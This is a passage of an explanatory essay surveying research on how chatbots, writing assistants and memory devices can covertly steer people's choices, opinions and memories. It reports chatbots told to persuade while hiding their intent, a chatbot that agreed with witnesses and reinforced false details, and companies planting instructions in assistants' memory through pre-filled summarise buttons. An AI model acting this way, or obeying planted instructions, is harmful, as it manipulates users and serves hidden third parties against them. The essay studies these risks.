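People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose, whether they used search or the chatbot. When the chatbot was told to persuade, people picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as they did with search.

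Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias score zero. It was low mainly because few people noticed any bias. When the chatbot was told to persuade, 22.3% of people reported a bias, and most of them could name the right books. When it was also told to hide its intent, 14.6% reported one. The paper's figures imply that around 12% of people using the search page also reported a bias, and their guesses about which books it favoured were not much better than chance. So hidden persuasion raised reports of bias only slightly above the background level. The survey question may itself have made some people suspicious, in which case even fewer would notice in ordinary use.

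The 40.7% figure is more relevant to the argument about hidden influence than the 61.2% figure. Hiding the attempt to persuade reduced the chatbot's advantage over search by about half, but the advantage was still large.

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but they did this so often that the effect of praise was hard to isolate. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, much as the chatbot did with Ines's other hotels. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so some other feature of the conversations might explain the link.

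When told to hide its intent, the chatbot described the other books more fully and wrote less extra text about the sponsored ones, which may be why it persuaded fewer people. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in politics. Their models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. If persuasion depends on the volume of information, hiding it makes it less effective, because a chatbot can't bring up dozens of facts about a tax in a conversation about something else without looking odd.

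Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and people the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It could also mean that people didn't care much which book they had, since about two thirds took the dollar in every group. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

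### Why a purchase is easier to steer

Someone choosing among unfamiliar novels usually has no opinion to defend and may be equally happy with several of them, whereas the covert political chatbot had to argue against a view its user already held.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when the researchers presented it as the bank's own chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. People had a good reason to care which fund they chose, so indifference can't fully explain the effect. Presumably, they also didn't trust their own ability to compare the funds.

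Sellers also have an advantage because their influence doesn't have to last long. A shopper asks for help, sees the options the chatbot has selected and decides within minutes. A change in someone's opinion about economic policy has to last until a survey or an election, and the person hears other arguments in the meantime.

People can also act on advice without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take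 political actions* (2026) as evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

The topic explains only part of the difference, since one open conversation moved political views by 21 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared several topics in one study of 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the most effect on financial decisions and the least on health, with public policy in between. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model more cautious and repetitive about health.

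Beliefs about practical matters can shift in a single conversation too. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, privacy or relationships. When the model had a hidden goal that could harm the user, such as encouraging spending or emotional dependence, users' beliefs moved about 10 points towards that goal on a 100-point scale. Hidden goals meant to benefit the user produced no significant shift in the intended direction, perhaps because many people already agreed with them. Tailoring the conversation to the person's profile made little difference.

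Much of the gap between the book and policy experiments is therefore probably because the bookselling chatbot spent the whole conversation on the choice it was meant to influence, while the covert political chatbot could only attempt persuasion when its subject came up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. One likely reason is limited exposure, since few people choose to spend 14 minutes listening to arguments about policy.

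People do choose to spend time asking for advice about purchases, and a slanted shopping assistant could steer each purchase separately without having a lasting effect on anyone's mind. If it steered Omar, the listener who came to love West African guitar music, to one publisher's thrillers every month, he might eventually start to like them, but the publisher would profit even if he didn't.

After a few dull books, Omar might realize that the assistant is steering him. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from a chatbot's bad advice. Participants discussed a series of questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time.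 When they didn't see the answers, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently correct one 38% of the time. Shopping gives Omar only partial feedback, because he can discover that a thriller bores him but not how much he would have enjoyed the books that the assistant played down.

### Help with writing and analysis

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions by suggesting words for them to use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

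That assistant used GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about several social issues. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position of the automatic suggestions, and most were again unaware of the bias. The extra information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift. It may also have occurred because people who accept a suggestion have, in a sense, made the argument themselves, which doesn't happen when they just read one. But both teams measured attitudes soon after the task, and the shifts may fade, as has been seen after persuasive conversations.

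Experts can be just as open to influence when AI helps them with their own work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent that wrote code, then recommended whether to extend a policy or end it. At several points in the analysis, there were two reasonable options. The researchers tossed a coin to decide which way the agent would lean, and it then made the best honest case for that option. The experts didn't know that the agent had been told which way to lean.

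The experts followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, when 50% would be expected by chance. They had the training to disagree and could see the agent's arguments, but they may have seen little reason to resist, since both options were defensible. A company that preferred one answer could exploit this without making the agent say anything false.

The experts mostly remembered which decisions they had made, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

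## How memory devices could change what people remember

Feeds and chatbots influence people mainly through the content they show. A memory device can also influence how people remember past events in their own lives, because people piece memories together from fragments and fill the gaps with expectations, current beliefs and things they learned later.

A false memory is a sincere recollection of something that didn't happen, or happened differently. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident, and their estimates of the cars' speed depended on whether the question used a verb like "hit" or "smashed". In another experiment, a quarter of participants came to falsely remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children. A larger repetition of the study found 35%, according to *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False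 Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

A memory device could alter what a person remembers at five points: when it selects what to record, when it summarises the recording, when it reminds the person of certain moments, when it ranks search results, and when someone or something changes the stored record. All but the last could alter memories without introducing anything false.

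### One disagreement, two accurate summaries

Suppose Ines wears a recorder at work and disagrees with her colleague Dev about when to launch a website. Dev says that her schedule leaves no time for testing, interrupts her twice, praises her budget and offers to do the testing himself. After ten minutes, they agree to delay the launch by two weeks. That evening, the app could show her either of these summaries:

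- Dev criticised your schedule and interrupted you twice. You agreed to delay the launch by two weeks.
- Dev praised your budget and offered to do the testing. You agreed to delay the launch by two weeks.

Every statement in both summaries is true. Ines reads one of them that night and again in a weekly review. A month later, Dev asks to join her next project, and she tries to recall how the disagreement went. If she read the critical summary, she remembers a colleague who talked over her until she gave in. If she read the friendly one, she remembers a colleague who spotted a problem and helped fix it.

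This is a hypothetical example, including what Ines recalls. Researchers do not seem to have tested how accurate summaries with different emphases affect people's memories a month later. There is evidence about some of the steps, but its strength varies widely.

### What the device records and what the summary keeps

Every memory device leaves something out. SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck and used in many memory studies, takes a picture every 30 seconds by default but records no sound, so it would have missed everything Dev said. *REMORA* (2026) describes a memory assistant that records speech from people who consent but takes no pictures, partly because bystanders objected to earlier cameras. That assistant would have recorded Dev's words but missed an apologetic smile.

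Chatbots with a memory are more selective, and the software chooses most of what they store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had stored about a group of users and found that it had created 96% of them without the users asking.

A device could also affect what its wearer notices. For *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (2023), Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues asked 12 experts on memory or extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) to imagine how the technology could manipulate memory. In three workshops, the experts came up with 48 scenarios. In some, glasses steer the wearer's attention during an event so that the wearer remembers certain parts of it. In others, glasses hide things that would bring back a memory, or a virtual reconstruction of a past event differs from what happened. The experts meant many of these to help people, for example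 by letting them forget something painful. The workshops didn't test whether any of the scenarios would work.

Summaries leave out far more than recordings do, and the rule for what to keep can introduce a slant that nobody intended. *Wearable Affective Memory Augmentation* (Pierce and Mann, 2021) describes prototype glasses that summarise conversations partly by how engaged people look. The software groups sentences with similar meanings and measures how far each one is from the centre of its group, where the most typical sentences are. It also estimates engagement from faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each distance by 1 minus the engagement score. The sentence with the lowest result in each group goes into the summary, so a higher engagement score makes a sentence more likely to be kept.

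Suppose Dev says calmly that the schedule leaves no time for testing, and later snaps that the schedule is a fantasy. The calm sentence is more typical of what was said about the schedule, with a distance of 0.4 against 0.6. But suppose the engagement scores are 0.2 for the calm sentence and 0.7 for the angry one. Multiplying each distance by one minus the engagement score gives 0.32 and 0.18, and the lower result is selected, so the angry sentence represents the whole discussion of the schedule. Pierce and Mann chose this design for a sensible reason: they wanted people to remember what mattered to the person they were talking to. They don't report what wearers of the glasses later remembered.

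### What the device brings back

Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, but can make related things harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. A memory device's daily review can include only a small part of the day, so it could make related events it leaves out harder to recall.

In *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018) tested this with objects instead of the usual laboratory word lists. In one experiment, students toured a university campus and learned six objects at each of several locations, such as a printer in the library. Half of the students then reviewed photographs of half of the objects from half of the locations, and had to name each object and recall a comment about it. In another experiment, 40 students photographed objects of their own choice in categories such as "something orange", and reviewed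 some of their pictures that afternoon. The table shows how many objects the students who did a review could remember.

| Objects | Tour, same day | Tour, a week later | Own photographs, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 79.8% | 65.8% | 79.8% |
| Not reviewed, but from the same location or category as reviewed ones | 52.9% | 40.4% | 51.3% |
| From locations or categories with no review | 59.7% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

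On the same day, reviewing the printer made students less likely to remember the other objects in the library. A week after the tour, that effect had shrunk to 3.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance, but the benefit of reviewing had not shrunk. Students still remembered about two thirds of the reviewed objects, compared with two fifths of the others from the same places. A device can therefore leave its wearer with a lopsided picture without weakening any memories. If Ines's weekly review keeps returning to Dev's interruptions, they may become most of what she can recall of the meeting, even if her memory of his offer fades no faster than it would have anyway.

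In a later experiment, Cinel and colleagues let people choose which of their own photographs they wanted to remember and which they wanted to forget, then built the review around those choices. The review helped people remember the first group and forget the second. A company could presumably build a review around its own choices instead.

Davies, Friday and colleagues (2015) had already warned in *Security and Privacy Implications of Pervasive Memory Augmentation* that an advertiser could bring back a customer's good experiences with a brand in the hope that the bad ones would fade. Or a device could remind someone walking past a luggage shop of the day their suitcase broke. Advertisers have long used memories to sell things, but have had to rely on general ones, such as family Christmases. A device could use a particular moment from last Christmas. The luggage example seems more realistic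 because it requires only a timely reminder and doesn't depend on anyone forgetting.

Real devices may also have weaker effects. Students in these experiments had to retrieve the answers themselves, and Cinel and colleagues cite research in which simply seeing some items again didn't make people forget others. The same may be true of someone who only glances at a summary. Recalling one thing can even help people remember others. In *Context Retrieval as a Critical Component in Selective Memory Retrieval*, Bäuml (2019) reviews experiments in which this happened and attributes an important role to people recovering the context of the original event. A reminder of Dev's interruption might therefore bring back the whole meeting, including the offer.

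### What a search returns first

SenseCam users had to browse their pictures. *REMORA* replaces browsing with direct answers to spoken questions, which is much less work, but the user doesn't see the material that the software passed over. If Ines asks how her meeting with Dev went, the software could correctly describe either the interruptions or the offer.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Pierce and Mann's glasses let wearers search a conversation by emotion. A search for anger finds the moment when faces looked angriest, even if the conversation was mostly friendly.

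Little direct evidence shows how the order of such results affects memory. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, putting sponsored books first barely changed what people chose. But those shoppers could see the other books, while someone who hears a single spoken answer has nothing to compare it with. Searching is also a form of review, so each question could strengthen the wearer's memory of whatever the answer contains.

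### Changing the record

Experiments on altered records have produced the clearest evidence of false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 pictures for about five seconds each. After a two-minute game of Pac-Man, the participants saw a second set. Depending on their group, it contained the same pictures, AI-edited versions, short AI-generated videos made from the originals, or videos made from the edited pictures. Only half of the pictures had edited versions, with changes such as a different expression on a woman's face or an added military vehicle. The participants then answered questions about the original pictures.

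On those 12 pictures, people who had seen the originals twice answered 18.9% of the questions wrongly, compared with 31.4% for people who saw edited pictures and 38.7% for people who saw videos of edited pictures. People who saw videos of unedited pictures answered 23.7% wrongly, but their difference from the group that saw the originals twice could have been due to chance. People who saw videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their wrong answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for the group that saw the originals twice.

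Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a false memory, although some were probably guesses. Others may have come from people who remembered both versions of a picture but not which was the original. That confusion could be just as harmful for a device user, particularly if their phone saves only the edited photo. But the participants had looked at pictures of strangers for only five seconds each, and someone who attended a wedding has many more memories to check an edited photo against.

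The edited pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image", but this didn't prevent the errors. The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether the labels reduced the number of errors.

In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, a chatbot added the false details in conversation. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery, then gave most of them an interview or survey with 25 questions, five of them misleading. One question asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered a written survey, and another answered a chatbot that followed a script. A third group talked to a chatbot running on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the camera question, this chatbot praised their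 attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. A control group had no interview. The table shows the share of the five false details that people later accepted.

| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

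The 36.4% is a share of details, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users whom the chatbot misled. Much of the effect also had little to do with AI, since the scripted chatbot, which only asked the questions, accounts for 16 of the 26 percentage points between the control group and the agreeable chatbot's group. After a week, the 26-point gap had narrowed to about 16 points because the control group had started to make more mistakes. The people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

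A memory device is more likely to summarize events for its owner than to question its owner about them, so a later experiment by some of the same researchers is closer to the case of Ines. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary written by GPT-4o, and others discussed the article with it. In half of these cases, the model mixed false points with true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. The paper's abstract states that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small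 enough to be due to chance.

That is mildly reassuring about summaries, but each group had only 36 people. By a common rule of thumb, a study that small can reliably detect only effects of about two thirds of a standard deviation or larger. The participants also read the summary once, within minutes of reading the article, when they still had a good chance of spotting an error. Ines could read her summary weeks after the meeting.

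Talking to a chatbot doesn't have to damage memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that mock witnesses who first gave a brief account to a chatbot remembered more accurately in a later interview with a person. The chatbot's questions and responses seem to matter more than the fact that it is a chatbot.

People can also remember an idea correctly but forget where it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of 184 people in Britain and the United States, found that participants misremembered which ideas they had produced with AI. Ines might likewise remember Dev as hostile without knowing whether she had formed that impression herself or got it from the app.

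These studies were all short. Participants spent minutes with the altered material, and the longest follow-up in the false-memory experiments was one week. Most of the events had no personal meaning for the participants, and largely the same researchers ran the three experiments in which AI supplied false details. There seems to be no long study that tests the memories of people who wear AI recorders in daily life. The closest is *VisionClaw* (2026), in which four of the researchers wore camera glasses connected to an AI agent from February through March that year while they commuted, cooked, shopped and saw friends. They studied what they used the glasses for but didn't test their memories.

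### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have already tried to tamper with the records that assistants keep about their users. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that the company's security researchers found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of checking links in emails. Typically, a web page offered a button for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request told the assistant to summarise the page, but also to remember the company behind the attempt as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

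All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal gangs, and one sold security products. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, where bad recommendations could do serious harm. Some went beyond asking for trust and tried to store whole passages of advertising.

Microsoft confirmed the attempts but didn't measure how often they succeeded. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods that had worked earlier no longer did. Its story of a finance chief who signs an expensive contract because of a planted entry is hypothetical. Nobody has measured how many users bought or believed anything as a result. Still, planted text could plausibly sway an assistant's advice. In the experiment with imaginary patients, a single advertisement made models choose the advertised drug more often. A planted entry could also affect many conversations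 instead of one.

These attempts change what the assistant has stored about a person rather than giving the person a false memory. The person then gets slanted advice that appears to reflect their own preferences. That would be hidden influence by Susser and colleagues' definition. Most assistants let users view and delete stored entries, so a user who looks through them could find the planted one. But if the assistant wrote nearly all the other entries without being asked, as in the ChatGPT data, one more unfamiliar entry may not stand out.

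### Could a device be part of someone's memory?

Tampering with a record might be worse than it looks if the record is part of the person. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that minds can include objects outside the body. It describes an imaginary man, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, gets there by recalling the address.

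Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does the same job for him. If a process would count as part of thinking inside the head, they see no good reason not to count it when it happens outside. In their view, Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

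Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook, but not every library book, as part of its reader's mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without a second thought. He also consciously accepted each piece of information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, someone who secretly changes the address in Otto's notebook changes one of his beliefs without touching his brain. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. By the same reasoning, an app that rewrote an old summary could change its user's beliefs before the user read the new version.

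Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a close connection to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. Defenders reply that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because its contents guide his actions as Inga's memory guides hers, not just because it is closely connected to him.

Robert Rupert doubts that notebooks are similar enough to human memory to count as memory. People remember things better if they worked them out themselves, for example, and old memories get in the way of forming new ones. Such findings would not hold in a science of memory that included notebooks, so Rupert would rather say that minds make heavy use of tools. Clark answers that a thing can play the role of memory without sharing these quirks. They disagree about how much similarity is needed, and it is hard to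 see how an experiment could settle that.

Even if the argument works for Otto, it doesn't fit most current devices well. The couple near Sacramento turned on their pendants only after work, and the app confused them with each other often enough to give them reason to doubt it. People also haven't consciously accepted most of what ChatGPT stores about them. Someone with dementia who relied on a device all day for years would be much closer to Otto.

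The case against tampering with Otto's notebook doesn't depend on whether it is part of his mind. Even if the notebook is only a tool, whoever changed the address has sent a vulnerable man to the wrong street. Changing the label on someone's medicine is likewise a serious wrong, even though the bottle is not part of the patient. The extended-mind view matters mainly for records that a person never consults. On that view, altering one could harm Otto immediately, whereas on the ordinary view it does not affect him until he reads it.

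### When a record protects its owner

Memory devices should be compared with ordinary memory, which makes many mistakes on its own. In the robbery experiment, people in the control group accepted nearly twice as many false details after a week, although no interviewer had misled them. In the experiment with edited pictures, even people who had seen the same unedited pictures twice answered almost a fifth of the questions wrong a few minutes later. A copy of the video or the pictures would have corrected most of these errors.

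Reviewing recordings can also help people recall more. Cinel and colleagues summarise many case studies in which patients with severe memory problems remembered events better after looking through SenseCam pictures than after reading a diary or doing neither. Healthy young people have benefited too. It is less clear whether the pictures help people remember anything that isn't visible in them. In some studies, SenseCam increased false memories when people had to recognise things rather than recall them.

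A record can also expose manipulation. A recording of the witness interview would show that the chatbot mentioned the car before the witness did. If Dev later denied having offered to do the testing, Ines could play him the recording. If her assistant began to favour one hotel chain, a dated log of its answers could show when the change started and might help her find the button she had clicked that week.

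This works only if the record is accurate and includes the part that matters. Davies and colleagues expected people to rely increasingly on recordings from equipment they don't control, such as a microphone in a meeting room. People might not consult a recording until long after it was made, when it would be practically impossible to tell whether it was accurate to begin with. *Securely Storing and Sharing Memory Cues in Memory Augmentation Systems* (2019) treats memory manipulation as a chief danger of these systems unless there are strong guarantees of provenance, meaning where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it.

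Guarantees of that kind wouldn't help Ines with her summary, because both versions are accurate and nobody has tampered with either. She would need the original recording, preferably stored where the company that writes the summaries can't alter it. A Bee wristband couldn't provide it, because it doesn't keep its audio. A full transcript would still let her find Dev's offer, if the software had transcribed it correctly and attributed it to him.

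She would also have to check the summary against the recording, which for a ten-minute disagreement means ten minutes of listening. People who buy a device to save themselves that time will probably read only the summary. Davies and colleagues doubted that many people would find time to go through what their devices had captured, and thought that systems that relied on people doing so would be of little use.

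## Whether small influences add up

Most of the political effects that researchers have measured for feeds and chatbots are small, and few of the studies lasted more than a few months. The argument's third premise, which people often take for granted, is that such effects persist or add up over years. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 pieces of misleading content and counted the "cumulative effect of repeated exposure" as one way an item could do harm. They judged what each item could contribute to such an effect, but didn't test whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate.

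### Four patterns

Suppose a feed pushes Ines's opinion slightly against bus lanes every week. Under steady addition, each push lasts, so her opinion moves further against them by the same amount every week.

If part of the shift fades each week, her opinion moves quickly at first and then slows. The further it has moved, the more it moves back each week, until that loss equals the new push and her opinion levels off.

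Influence reinforces itself if the shift it causes in someone's views strengthens the next push. The more Ines dislikes bus lanes, the more posts against them she clicks on, and the more such posts the feed shows her.

Lock-in occurs if a temporary push leads her to make a lasting choice, such as following the three campaigners against bus lanes. Lock-in and fading can occur together, because her opinion might drift back if she stopped seeing the campaigners' posts.

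### One point after eight weeks

A simple model covers the first two patterns. Let x(t) be the shift in Ines's opinion after t weeks, e the weekly push and d the share of the shift that she loses each week:

x(t+1) = (1 − d)·x(t) + e

The shift stops growing when the weekly loss, d·x, equals the push, e, so it levels off at e/d. If d is zero, it never levels off.

Suppose an experiment finds a shift of 1 point after eight weeks, about what Velez and colleagues found for covert argument by a chatbot. If none of the shift fades, each week added 0.125 points, and the shift will reach 6.5 points after a year if the influence continues. If 10% of the shift fades each week, each week must have added about 0.176 points, and the shift will level off near 1.75 points.

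The table adds invented examples of the other two patterns. In the self-reinforcing case, the existing shift grows by 5% a week instead of fading, whether or not the system is still running. In the lock-in case, 10% of the shift fades each week, but the accounts that Ines follows supply the whole push once the system is off.

| Pattern | Week 8 | Week 16 | Week 52 | Week 16, if the system stops at week 8 |
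|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady addition | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Decay to a plateau | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| Self-reinforcement | 1.0 | 2.5 | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| Lock-in | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.75 | 1.4 |

Researchers can't use an eight-week result to tell these patterns apart. They would need to keep the system running and measure again, and also switch it off for some people and see what effect remains. They need the second test because lock-in looks the same as ordinary decay while the system is running.

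Waiting also makes the patterns much easier to distinguish. At week 16, steady addition and decay differ by only 0.57 points. In the study by Velez and colleagues, 1 point equalled 0.034 standard deviations (SD), so this difference would be about 0.02 SD, and detecting it would take roughly 40,000 people per group. After a year, the difference would be 4.75 points, or about 0.16 SD, and around 600 people per group would be enough.

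### How quickly effects fade

The chatbot follow-ups give some idea of d. The effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* faded over one month by the equivalent of about 20% a week, and those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues faded over about ten months by an average of only 4% or 5% a week. A shift of 1 point after eight weeks would level off at about 1.2 points at the faster rate and about 3.3 at the slower one. Both rates come from people who had one or two openly persuasive conversations, so they may not apply to covert influence, but neither implies anything close to 6.5 points after a year.

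In the model, the same share of the effect fades every week, which is probably wrong. If a tenth of each push in the 10% example never faded, this permanent part would grow by about 0.9 points a year without limit. After ten years, it would be about five times as large as the plateau. For very slow influence, a small permanent part of the effect would therefore matter more than a large temporary part. Ten months is too short to show whether the remaining effect in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues was permanent or still fading.

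Some effects don't seem to fade in the first two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports on about 50 people who discussed moral judgements with a chatbot that tried to change them. An index of how far their judgements moved in the intended direction was 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. But the index also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two chatbots grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. This is better evidence that the effect lasted for two weeks than that it grew, and the sample was very small.

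### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger change in what people watched. Their study, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers paid 304 viewers $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN in September 2020, while 459 others kept their usual habits. The paid group watched for an average of 5.8 hours a week. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they had to pass quizzes about the programmes and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

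Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. Their views shifted even though they were committed Trump supporters with a low opinion of CNN. The researchers found no effect on how they voted.

About two months later, most had stopped watching CNN, and the changes in their opinions had faded. Kalla was more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, calling the later data inconclusive. Fading would fit the plateau pattern, in which effects fade once a push stops. We can't tell from it what would have happened if people had watched CNN for years, because only the payments kept them watching.

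### Choices that outlast the push

Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X who had followed new accounts while using the algorithm kept following them after switching it off. Television viewers who stop watching CNN have no similar list of accounts that would keep showing them its coverage.

In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues tried to create a lasting change of this kind. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, they paid people to change their browser settings and the accounts they followed on social media so that they would see more news from either the left-leaning HuffPost or the right-leaning Fox News. Records of about 19 million web visits showed that the change in people's news consumption lasted at least eight weeks.

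But their opinions hardly changed. Lock-in can prolong an influence, but if the influence is too weak to affect someone's opinion, prolonging it may achieve nothing. The researchers did find one lasting effect: both groups trusted the mainstream media less, up to a year later. They suggest that their other measures could have missed subtle, cumulative effects. A loss of trust is a plausible candidate, because it could change how a person responds to all the news they read afterwards.

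### Repeating a claim

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for a shortage of small studies with weak results.

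Most researchers repeated statements only a few times, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated how true the statements seemed. In the first experiment, repeated statements scored 4.49 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.76 for new ones.

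Belief kept rising with repetition, but more and more slowly. The biggest gain came when people encountered a statement for the second time. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of exposures added about the same amount. On such a curve, a claim about bus lanes that Ines saw once a week would gain only about 1.8 times as much credibility in a year as in the first eight weeks, even if none of the effect faded.

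Some of the influence would probably fade. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that the effect should shrink with longer delays because the statement feels less familiar and becomes harder to process again. A feed could counter this by showing the statement regularly, but that would do more to maintain belief than to increase it.

The repetition experiments are therefore weak evidence that small influences add up steadily. They also mostly used claims that participants had no reason to care about. A person who hears 27 times that the zipper comes from Norway has no opposing view to defend, unlike someone who already has an opinion about immigration.

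### When bias feeds back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) investigated whether people and AI systems can amplify each other's errors. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

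The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. On new sets, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the lean towards "more sad" because people's answers were inconsistent. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it can improve its score by giving the more common answer more often. When the researchers trained it on random answers that leaned 53% towards "more sad", it gave that answer every time, but when they used accurate answers with the same lean, it didn't amplify the lean.

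Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets each, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers. This rose to 50.7% in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant increase. Among people who believed the network was another person, the rate reached only 55.3%, so part of the effect came from how people regarded AI.

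The experiment shows people's bias growing with repeated exposure, but it doesn't show a spiral. The network's bias stayed at about 65% while people moved towards it, so their answers might have levelled off around there. In a spiral, the network would learn from the second group's more biased answers, become more biased itself and then influence people again. The researchers didn't test this. Many real feeds do learn from their users' responses, since platforms such as LinkedIn retrain their ranking models every day on what members have just done.

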